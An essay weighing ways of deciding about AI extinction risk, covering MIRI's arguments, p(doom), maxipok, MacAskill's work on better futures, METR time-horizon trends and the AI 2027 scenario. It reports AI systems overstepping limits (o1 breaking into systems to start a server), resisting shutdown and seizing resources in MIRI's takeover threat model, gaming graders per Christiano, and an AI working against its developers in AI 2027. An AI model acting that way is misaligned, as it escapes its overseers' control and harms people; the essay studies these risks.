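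In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky said he was usually fine with ignoring a one-off probability of 0.1%, but that 10% was much too high to leave out of a major strategic decision. He would still be uncomfortable building his life around a 10% chance. If an asteroid had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and nobody was trying to stop it, he would keep working on AI and be "screaming pretty loudly about the asteroid on the side". These are rough habits, not a theory, and the 0.1% cutoff has the usual problem that whether a risk falls below it depends on how someone divides up the risks.

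### Fermi's 10%

A person who ignores tiny probabilities can be tempted to make up tiny probabilities for anything inconvenient. Yudkowsky calls this being half-rational, and his example comes from the history of the atomic bomb.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Fermi called them a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would be alarmed if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia.

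Yudkowsky thinks the lesson of Fermi's low estimate for a nuclear chain reaction is that Fermi should have given a higher number, even though the episode looks like a perfect case for multiplying a low probability by a high impact. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but a demonstration wasn't to be expected by then even if chain reactions were possible, and Yudkowsky says known physics gave no reason to think them unlikely. He suspects that Fermi was playing the sceptic and would have said 1% or one in 10,000 if he had anticipated Rabi's reply.

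Several commenters defended Fermi. One pointed out that ordinary matter doesn't blow itself up, which is some evidence against chain reactions. Another quoted Fermi's colleague Herbert Anderson, who wrote that nothing known at the time guaranteed that splitting uranium would release the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Physicists had to measure whether it did. If that is right, 10% was a defensible estimate, and what Yudkowsky calls the default depended on a fact that nobody had yet checked. Now that we know chain reactions work, it is easy to overestimate how obvious they were beforehand.

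### From a mechanism to a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning about AI goes roughly like this:

1. Find the mechanism that will produce the outcome.
2. Ask what it leads to by default, if nobody does anything unusual.
3. Ask what could change that.
4. Act on whichever change is most likely to lead to a good outcome.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) covers all four. The mechanism is the way companies train AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well. They don't write down its goals, and they can't reliably tell which goals produced the behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy.

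Companies also want AI that keeps going when a long task gets difficult, so they train for persistence. The book describes a test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had forgotten to start one of the servers, but o1 found an open port, started the server itself and completed the task.

MIRI argues that a far more capable system of this kind would come into conflict with people, because having more resources and nobody able to switch it off would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. MIRI expects people to lose. It compares the system, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than we do, and so do about 200 years of thinking every week. The system wouldn't need to hate people to harm them, just as builders don't need to hate the crabgrass they clear from a construction site.

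MIRI rejects most of the things that might change this outcome. It thinks tests in safe settings can't show how a system will behave once it is able to take over, just as watching someone play a board game won't tell you whether they would abuse real power. It doesn't trust a crash research programme either, because too few experts could tell a good solution from a fatal one. A real solution might take several generations of researchers.

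The remaining option is to stop. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing on how to order a shutdown. It hopes that people who oppose a ban will still support the switch because it would also help with smaller accidents.

MIRI thinks extinction is the most likely outcome and a worldwide halt is the best available way to avoid it. It can hold this view without thinking a halt is likely, as long as it thinks a halt is more likely to save us than anything else is.

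This kind of reasoning also produces simple advice. In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer groups with more impressive staff, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Compared with MIRI, most people in AI safety, including Alexander, are uncertain and confused.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI separate "hard calls", which nobody can make reliably, from "easy calls", which are predictable even though the details aren't. They consider extinction from superintelligence an easy call, though MIRI doesn't claim to know how it would happen. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. Your lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, although nobody knows which numbers will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, although nobody can calculate where each molecule will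 go.

This is a good answer to people who find uncertainty comforting. MIRI compares them to someone who says their chance of winning the lottery must be 50% because they will either win or lose.

But the likely outcome is easy to judge for the lottery and the ice cube because we understand them well and have watched them many times, whereas we have never seen a superintelligence. In place of experience, MIRI argues that most possible goals would be bad for people. That matters only if training produces goals more or less at random, and companies train their models precisely to prevent that. MIRI replies that training shapes behaviour without reliably shaping goals, and most of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

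Easy calls can also fail. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. In an older post, *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky warned that predictions that seem forced should be relatively rare, because the future is hard to predict. He tried to ask which outcomes were possible and which were ruled out, rather than what would happen.

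### Why Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom)

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. But MIRI gives this number as a summary at the end of its argument and doesn't use it to calculate an expected value.

Yudkowsky wishes people would stop trading p(doom) numbers. In a thread on X, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he said that p(doom) had become something like an astrological sign. He said that few people have the training to express their beliefs as numbers, and that he doesn't force his own mind to do it. He also complained that people with the same number can have completely different views of how things work, and said that we need to know the chance of doom given a particular action.

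Suppose one person thinks extinction is 90% likely without an international treaty and 10% likely with one, and gives the treaty even odds. Their p(doom) is 50%. Another person also has a p(doom) of 50%, but thinks a treaty would make no difference to the risk. Only the first person has a reason to campaign for the treaty.

Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. This makes them reveal more of their reasoning, but the question still involves probabilities. One commenter asked whether a policy "prevents" extinction if it lowers the chance to 50%, to 10%, or only to zero. Others asked whose policy he meant, since a treaty and a company rule are very different. Another commenter defended the numbers because they let people check whether their beliefs are consistent, as the treaty example does.

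### Planning for likely worlds or convenient ones

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post saying that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he did think humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, and he seriously advised people to work to raise the log odds of survival anyway.

If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising them from 1:99 (a 1% chance) to 2:99 (about 2%) counts as much as raising them from 1:1 (50%) to 2:1 (67%). By expected value, the second improvement is worth about 17 times as much as the first. But from any given starting point, the action that raises the log odds most also raises the probability most, so using log odds mainly changes how people feel about their work. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" but in 80 seconds* explains that people lose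 heart when nothing they do can make survival likely. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that survival is likely. Yudkowsky suggests changing the goal instead.

Yudkowsky was especially worried about people who adopt a convenient belief because they think they will die otherwise. A researcher might assume that alignment is easy, since the work is hopeless if it isn't. One such assumption may do little harm, but people tend to add more. If the researcher also assumes that rival companies will cooperate and that there are 20 years left, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of being true, the plan is designed for one world in 1,000. Yudkowsky admits that lucky surprises happen, but he thinks they are unlikely to take the form someone hoped for, and more likely to help people who have prepared for their actual situation.

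In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that the log odds are the right thing to maximise. But he finds "dying with dignity" depressing and doubts that it would help him maximise them. He instead takes his advice from card games, where an "out" is a card that could still win you the game. If you will lose next turn unless you draw one of two cards, you should play as though you will draw one, because playing safe would only delay the loss.

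Both pieces of advice can be right. A card player knows what is in the deck, so they can pick the most likely out (a card that would win them the hand) and exclude everything else. Nobody has such a list for AI, and it is easy to mistake a pleasant assumption for an out.

*continue working on hard alignment! don't give up!* multiplies the chance that alignment is hard by how much good you could do in that case, and compares the result with the same product for the case where alignment is easy. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is hard. A project that would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point in hard worlds adds 0.9 points overall. A project that would raise it by 20 points in easy worlds adds two, so it is the better choice. But if other people would solve the easy version anyway, and the second project would add only five points there, it adds 0.5 overall and is the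 worse choice. The post concludes that acting as if alignment is easy is a mistake. People who reason this way to avoid expected-value calculations are still doing one, although they are counting chances of survival rather than happy lives.

The 2022 post is also in tension with the 2013 one. If survival is extremely unlikely, work on AI may itself be a long shot, and some LessWrong readers asked why they shouldn't work on dangers they had a better chance of preventing. Another reader answered that even a 1% chance of survival would be far too high to give up on. Yudkowsky has said the 2022 post never gave an absolute number, which matters because if he thought the chance was well below 0.1%, he would normally ignore it.

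### Optimists can reason the same way

Someone can go through the same four steps and expect AI to go well. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call AI a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. Organisations take a long time to adopt such technologies, and people find faults and fix them along the way. On this view, the default is gradual change, with accidents we can recover from. Cowen's confidence also comes partly from how earlier inventions turned out.

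Both sides can find precedents. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares list dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. He answers with predicted disasters that never came, including Malthus's population collapse and the Y2K computer bug. Neither list is good evidence of how often such warnings come true, since each side chose its own cases. Y2K is also ambiguous, because programmers spent years fixing the problem before the deadline.

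In *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a blogger criticises people who doubt every particular story about AI killing everyone but still vaguely worry that it might. He objects to the idea that smaller past disasters imply at least a 1% or 5% chance of a vastly larger, unprecedented one. Yudkowsky would probably dislike that vague percentage too, since both men want a mechanism, though they disagree about whether there is a convincing one.

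Karnofsky takes a middle position in *Success without dignity*, which describes how humanity might avoid catastrophe without having prepared very well. Developers would first have to keep roughly human-level AI from turning on people, and then keep it aligned as it became more capable. He thinks that once we had safe human-level AI, the world would probably change so much that almost any outcome would be possible. If so, we can learn little about what happens later from a default forecast based on present methods and researchers.

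The optimists and MIRI disagree most about whether we will get a second try. In Quirk's account of the book, researchers can test their theories before AI is able to kill us, but after that the theories have to work the first time. The authors compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch. The history of technology is a good guide if AI fails first in small ways that resemble the big failures, but it is of little use if the first serious failure is also the last, because people fixed most earlier technologies after something had gone wrong.

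### When the mechanism is wrong

Someone who judges the outcome directly risks becoming too attached to one mechanism. MIRI's case for extinction has four main claims: AI won't stop at human level, it will pursue goals, the goals will be wrong, and the result will be lethal. If each claim is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 66% likely. For the conclusion to be more than 90% likely, the claims have to average about 97%. They may be that likely, but that is a lot of confidence to have in each of four claims about something nobody has built.

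According to a review in Lawfare, the book's argument depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The review grants that the book's comparison with evolution is useful for building intuition, but says it isn't decisive unless the authors address how AI training differs from evolution, which they mostly don't. A commenter suggested that they had done this in the book's online supplement. One difference is that developers choose the training examples, test the result and try again, whereas evolution had no plan for what people should want. This should make training better than evolution at producing the intended goals, but not necessarily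 good enough for a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's record is a reason for caution. According to Shariatmadari, he once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". In the 2013 post, he argued that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, ought to work if we take current physics at face value. He may be right about what is physically possible and still be badly wrong about what will happen and when. Shariatmadari fairly adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right this time.

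### The number behind "likely"

Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI with human feedback, has reached a similar judgement from a different starting point. Yudkowsky's 2022 post had dismissed Christiano's research plans as having no chance of working. In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. He describes a mechanism and gives a rough likelihood, without estimating what the future is worth.

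It is unclear what probability Christiano means by "high". In 2023, he had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit. If he now means about 20%, the most likely outcome is still no takeover by November 2029, and a person who acted only on the single most likely outcome would ignore him. That person should put the risk ahead of everything else if he means 60%. Direct judgement can consider a few likely outcomes, but someone still has to decide whether 20% is likely enough to include. Yudkowsky's remark about asteroids suggests that he would include it.

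Soares avoids percentages in a different way. RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025) reports his view that someone born today has a better chance of dying from something AI does than of finishing high school. This comparison sounds less technical than a p(doom) but implies one. If nine in ten children would finish high school as long as AI didn't kill them first, the claim is true only if the chance of AI killing them before then is above about 47%.

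Even a stated probability can hide how little somebody knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but it could be anything from one in six to two in three, depending on the other sides. Someone who could pay to see those sides would learn more from "I've only seen half the die" than from "33%".

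Quirk thinks the exact probability that superintelligence would turn on us doesn't matter. He is less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that it would, but he says we shouldn't build it whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%. Many people would agree, but Jones's planner would take the gamble at 10% and refuse it at 50% if γ is 2 and AI halves mortality. Quirk can ignore this difference only because he has already decided that no benefit from superintelligence is worth a 10% chance of extinction.

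## When do the two methods give different answers?

Even Quirk's blanket refusal depends on a judgement about what superintelligence is worth. In one simple kind of case, nobody has to make one, because ranking actions by probability gives the same order as ranking them by expected value.

### When only two outcomes are possible

Suppose the future will be either good, with value G, or catastrophic, with value C. An action that gives the good outcome a probability p has an expected value of

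p × G + (1 − p) × C = C + p × (G − C).

If a different action gives the good outcome a probability q, the first action is better by

(p − q) × (G − C).

G − C is positive and is the same whichever actions we compare, so the action with the highest chance of the good outcome always has the highest expected value. Say three projects would raise that chance from 90% to 91%, 93% and 95%. If G is 100 and C is 0, they gain 1, 3 and 5. Making G a trillion or C −1,000 makes all three gains bigger but leaves their order alone. Two people who disagree completely about the stakes can therefore agree about which project to choose. (Values mattered in the toy case because not building was a third outcome, worth 50.)

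Bostrom's *maxipok* rule relies on this shortcut. Under this rule, people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky's advice to work on the odds of survival has much the same form. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb at best, and says the idea of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

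The blog post *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* describes a version of this picture that is common among people who worry about AI, in which everyone dies if nobody solves alignment and the result is close to utopia if somebody does. The blogger rejects this picture, but if it were right, p(doom) would be nearly all a planner needed to know about how good the future was likely to be.

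### When safety costs something now

The proof assumes that every action requires the same sacrifice. If an action raises the chance of the good outcome by Δ but requires an extra sacrifice c, it is worth taking only when Δ × (G − C) is greater than c. Someone who ranked actions by probability alone would accept any sacrifice for the smallest increase in that chance.

In a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher William MacAskill said that, at $10 million per life, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country (Tremlett, 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*). For 340 million people, the figure is about $3.4 trillion. A $5 trillion programme that removed this risk would therefore cost more than it was worth if only American lives counted. If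 it removed the same risk for everyone in the world, and all their lives counted equally, it would be worth more than $80 trillion.

Tremlett doubted that the $10 million figure means much here, because government departments designed it for much smaller trade-offs. But a planner who drops it still needs some way to decide when safety costs too much.

Delay raises the same problem. In Bostrom's and Binder's timing models, a planner who counts future generations will wait for much smaller gains in safety than one who doesn't. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay as the claim that the harm from delaying medical breakthroughs is negligible compared with losing every future generation.

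A commenter on *Doom as a bad method, not a utopia trade-off* replied that most people don't think this way. The commenter argued that driving dangerously fast isn't a mistake if you would die of old age before finishing the drive at a safe speed. Most decision-makers are over 40, so many of them would die before the end of a safe drive that takes 40 years.

Direct judgement is enough when the loss is very small or the gain very large. We can see that a week's delay is worth a ten-percentage-point cut in extinction risk without putting a value on the future. But whether a ten-year delay is worth a one-point cut depends on whose lives count.

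### When success is likely but failure means extinction

Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of killing everyone. A person who looks only at the most likely outcome expects success and launches, and would do the same if the chance of success were 51%.

Now suppose another year of testing would cut the risk to 1% but lower the value of success from 100 to 99, because the benefits would arrive later. Success is the most likely outcome either way, and it is slightly better without the wait, so someone who judges by the most likely outcome skips the testing. Testing first has the higher expected value, about 98 compared with 90 for launching now.

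Someone could avoid this mistake without calculating an expected value, by treating a 10% chance of extinction as likely enough to ask what might cause it and whether a year of testing would find the fault. The woman in the toy case, who gave the 10% no weight when she decided to build, could make the same mistake unless her precautions included being willing to wait.

### When some good futures are much better than others

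Let utopia be worth 1, mediocre survival 0.01 and extinction 0. Life in the mediocre future may be pleasant by today's standards. The 0.01 means only that utopia would be 100 times better. Compare two projects:

- A survival project moves five percentage points of probability from extinction to mediocre survival. It gains 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
- A utopia project moves one percentage point from mediocre survival to utopia. It gains 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

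The utopia project is worth about 20 times as much, although it does nothing for humanity's chance of survival. Someone who ranked the projects by how much they improve that chance would choose the other one.

If mediocre survival has value m, the survival project gains 0.05 × m and the utopia project gains 0.01 × (1 − m), so the survival project is better whenever m is more than one-sixth.

It also depends on assuming that every world saved from extinction ends up mediocre. Suppose the starting chances are 20% for extinction, 70% for mediocre survival and 10% for utopia. Worlds that survive then have a one-in-eight chance of becoming utopias. If the worlds saved by the survival project have the same chance, the project gains about 0.0067, which is two-thirds as much as the utopia project. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a world that needed saving is more likely to be badly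 coordinated or poorly run, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain. The true gain is therefore probably between 0.0005 and 0.0067.

With these starting chances, the future has an expected value of 0.107, of which utopia contributes 0.1. Some utilitarians had already argued on similar grounds that p(utopia) matters more than p(doom). They think a universe arranged to produce as much happiness as possible could be worth so much more than ordinary human lives around every star that the latter would barely affect the total. p(doom) still matters, because people have to survive to reach utopia. If the risk of extinction fell from 20% to 10% and survivors kept their one-in-eight chance of utopia, p(utopia) would rise from 10% to 11.25%.

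This example counts against ranking projects by the chance of survival, but not necessarily against maxipok. A permanent loss of 99% of the future's possible value fits the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, so mediocre survival may not be an OK outcome. In Yudkowsky's prediction market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, an outcome is okay only if it achieves at least 20% of the attainable value and spares everyone alive from death or other awful fates. Someone using that standard would choose the utopia project, which also has the higher expected value. But they would see no benefit in improving a future from 25% of the attainable value to 100%, since both are okay.

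### Forethought's case against maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi for the research organisation Forethought, argues that maxipok also goes wrong over losses too small to be existential catastrophes. The paper divides the gain from an action x, compared with a baseline b in which the effort is wasted, into two parts:

gain = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

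P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. One part of the gain in expected value comes from raising P and the other from raising K, but people who follow Maxipok count only the part from raising P.

In the paper's main example, terrorists will soon have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the worse future subtracts 5. Someone following maxipok would create the world government and lower the expected value of the future by 4.

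MacAskill also thinks there is more room to improve the futures in which we survive than to make survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing all the risk would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of those futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as removing all the risk.

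This argument gets weaker as p(doom) rises. At a 50% risk, perfecting the surviving futures is worth nine times as much as removing the risk, and at 90% the two are equal. MacAskill makes this point himself in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* More importantly, nobody can fully solve either problem, so a planner needs to know how much progress an effort would make. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, and concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly equal priorities.

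Maxipok would still be reliable if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this claim *Dichotomy*. One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will gradually work out what is best and do it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

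The future could fall between nearly worthless and nearly perfect even if the best use of resources is so much better than all the others that nothing else counts, as another argument suggests it may be. Several groups could divide the stars between them. If a group devoted to the best use controlled 30% of the resources, the future would achieve about 30% of its possible value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, pointed out that division among a vast number of groups might have the opposite effect, because the differences between groups would average out. Most surviving futures would then be about equally good, and the main task would again be to survive.

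Other comments on *Against Maxipok* defended maxipok as a rule of thumb, to be judged by how well it works compared with other simple rules. One commenter suggested that most ways of permanently missing the best futures would leave us with less than a tenth of their value. These would count as existential catastrophes, so someone following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. This is a good defence of using the rule most of the time, but it doesn't apply to the world government case, where the loss is only 5%.

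MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which are events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This covers more of what matters, but it requires estimating whether an event meets the 0.1% threshold. Maxipok is attractive largely because it avoids such estimates.

### Can anyone steer towards the better futures?

Extinction is permanent, but other changes may not last. In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of improving values and institutions would fade over time unless some event locked them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

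MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways lock-in could happen. An AI that enforced a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals hadn't changed. Groups that settled different star systems might also keep them indefinitely, because the distances between systems favour defenders. One forum commenter doubted that an AI would stay the same even if its goals were fixed, since new evidence could gradually change how it understood them. Nobody has tested any of this over a century, let alone the billions of years the argument covers.

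In the three-outcome example, the utopia project needs to work only about 5% as reliably as the survival project to be equally valuable. But a project can also backfire. If it is as likely to lower the probability of utopia by a percentage point as to raise it by one, its expected gain is zero.

The problem is worse when survival is unlikely, according to the LessWrong post *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*. If the chance of extinction is 99%, something very unusual must have happened in the worlds that survive. Perhaps terrorists destroyed the data centres, or civilisation collapsed before anyone built superintelligence. Such worlds are hard to plan for and differ greatly from one another. Giving governments more power over AI companies might improve a future in which unusually sensible governments saved us, but worsen one in which reckless governments started a nuclear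 war that happened to stop AI. Whatever saved us might also undo the policies we had put in place.

The post concludes that people who think survival is unlikely should concentrate on survival, even if the best futures are hundreds of times better than middling ones. MIRI can therefore put survival first without believing that all futures in which humanity survives are equally good. Greg Colbourn, who advocates pausing AI and took part in the symposium, put the risk of extinction at about 90% without a global moratorium and doubted that other work would have time to pay off.

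### Does value level off?

The case for aiming at utopia also depends on the best futures being far better than good ones. MacAskill asked the symposium to imagine a large, happy and peaceful civilisation that stays in the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If value rises in proportion to the resources people use well, this civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value.

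MacAskill finds that hard to believe. A gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times as large would then be worth twice as much as the first civilisation for certain, and he thinks taking it would be wrong. If value has a ceiling instead, he thinks the solar-system civilisation probably reaches more than half of the maximum. If that civilisation is the mediocre future in the three-outcome example, m is greater than 0.5. The survival project then gains at least 0.025, compared with at most 0.005 for the utopia project, so putting survival first is right after all.

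But a limit on how good outcomes can be doesn't imply a limit on how bad they can be. Ten times as many people in agony seems roughly ten times as bad. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that a universe filled with suffering could then be more than 10²² times as bad as the solar-system civilisation is good, so even a one in 10²² chance of it would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. A forum commenter replied that people whose lives were worse than death could choose to die, so few such lives would probably exist unless someone deliberately created suffering as a threat.

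Anyone who rejects fanaticism can dismiss a one in 10²² chance, but a 5% chance of a future full of suffering would be much harder to ignore. Maxipok gives no reason to prefer extinction to endless suffering, because it puts both in the same category.

### Whose utopia?

People who want very different futures can still agree that they don't want to die. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. If each country promoted its own utopia, their efforts could largely cancel out, whereas their efforts to prevent extinction would add up.

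MacAskill thinks the wide support for human survival also weakens the case for working on it, because governments will probably spend heavily on it once the dangers become obvious. Hardly anybody is working on how to use the resources of other star systems well, so an extra person might achieve more there. But people may neglect a problem because they can't agree on what would count as solving it. Tyler John, another participant, said that changing humanity's long-run direction amounts to a power grab by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

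MacAskill tries to avoid this by refusing to describe utopia. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures contain, and recommends aiming for *viatopia*, a society that can find its own way to them. In such a society, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while keeping their options open. Some practical steps, such as putting expiry dates on treaties about space or the rights of digital minds, need no agreement about utopia. Spreading power widely is harder to separate from politics. It makes a permanent dictatorship less likely, but it could also make it harder to stop the terrorists in the world-government example.

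### One likely outcome, or all of them?

People who act on the single most likely outcome will skip a year of testing that would prevent most of a 10% risk of extinction. The answer also depends on how someone groups the outcomes, as it did with Alexander's 50% rule. Suppose extinction has a 40% chance, and survival under democracy, under a dictator and under a benevolent AI have a 20% chance each. Extinction is then the most likely outcome. If we group the other three together, survival becomes the most likely, at 60%. According to a warning in Yudkowsky's market, people also tend to give an outcome more probability when someone splits it into many subcategories.

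The main chance therefore has to include every outcome with a substantial probability. Extinction and survival both qualify in this example, however we divide up survival. As with the road crossings, a planner should add up the chances of all the ways a danger could arise before deciding to ignore it. They should also distinguish between good futures when an action could affect which one we get, as the world government would.

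A planner who judges the likely outcome directly can often decide without putting values on the outcomes. Testing an AI system for another year does little harm if the system is safe, and may save everyone if it isn't. Deciding whether to set up a world government is harder, because one would make extinction less likely but every surviving future worse. To decide whether a 1% chance of losing everything is worse than a certain loss of 5% of the future's value, the planner has to compare the sizes of the losses as well as their probabilities.

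## How are likely trajectories worked out, and how accurate have they been?

People mostly work out AI's likely trajectory by extending a measured trend or by describing the future one period at a time. In "nearcasting", Holden Karnofsky instead assumes that the key events will come soon and asks what people should do about them.

### Extending a trend

The best-known trend comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

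1. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon. METR also reports the length at 80%.

The horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date, so a forecaster can extend the trend. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra started from a model with a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth might have been faster, so she guessed 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40.

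By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that a new model had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, although METR had so few tasks of that length that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but the forecast Cotra abandoned in March now looks fairly accurate.

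The forecaster also has to choose which part of the trend to extend. METR's older estimate was that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131 after a change in the tasks, and the November figure is 3.6 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to models trained to reason before answering. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to a working year (about 2,000 hours) by autumn 2028. At seven months per doubling, this would take until mid-2030.

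*METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 post, put growth at ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The slowdown hasn't shown up yet, since a doubling every 3.6 months still amounts to growth of ten times a year.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. At the present pace, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about four months, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A more awkward finding, from Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, is that tasks that take people two minutes are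 almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, so a straight line on METR's chart doesn't represent steady progress in ability.

The main difficulty is deciding what a time horizon implies about the world. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while most jobs involve other people and background knowledge. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do an experienced employee's daily work, and that the models it tests do worse on messier tasks. To predict economic change or a catastrophe from a 27-hour horizon, a forecaster also has to predict what people and AI systems will do next.

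### Writing the future one period at a time

A scenario provides such an account. The writer describes the next few months based on current trends and what the main actors want, then assumes those events have happened and asks what would follow.

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo forecast AI progress year by year from 2022 to 2026 in a blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw a wave of excitement about chatbots, better results from models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million, and American controls on exports of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date could take the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

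Kokotajlo also got things wrong. He expected AI to match expert players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but Meta's Cicero had already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into ideological territories, which has happened much less than he described. A single impressive post is also limited evidence for the method, because many people publish predictions and we remember the ones that came true.

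OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They drew on separate forecasts of computing power, coding automation, the speed of later progress, AI systems' goals and the security of AI companies. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

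In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. AI automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story branches in the autumn, when researchers find evidence that the company's newest system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company goes back to safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

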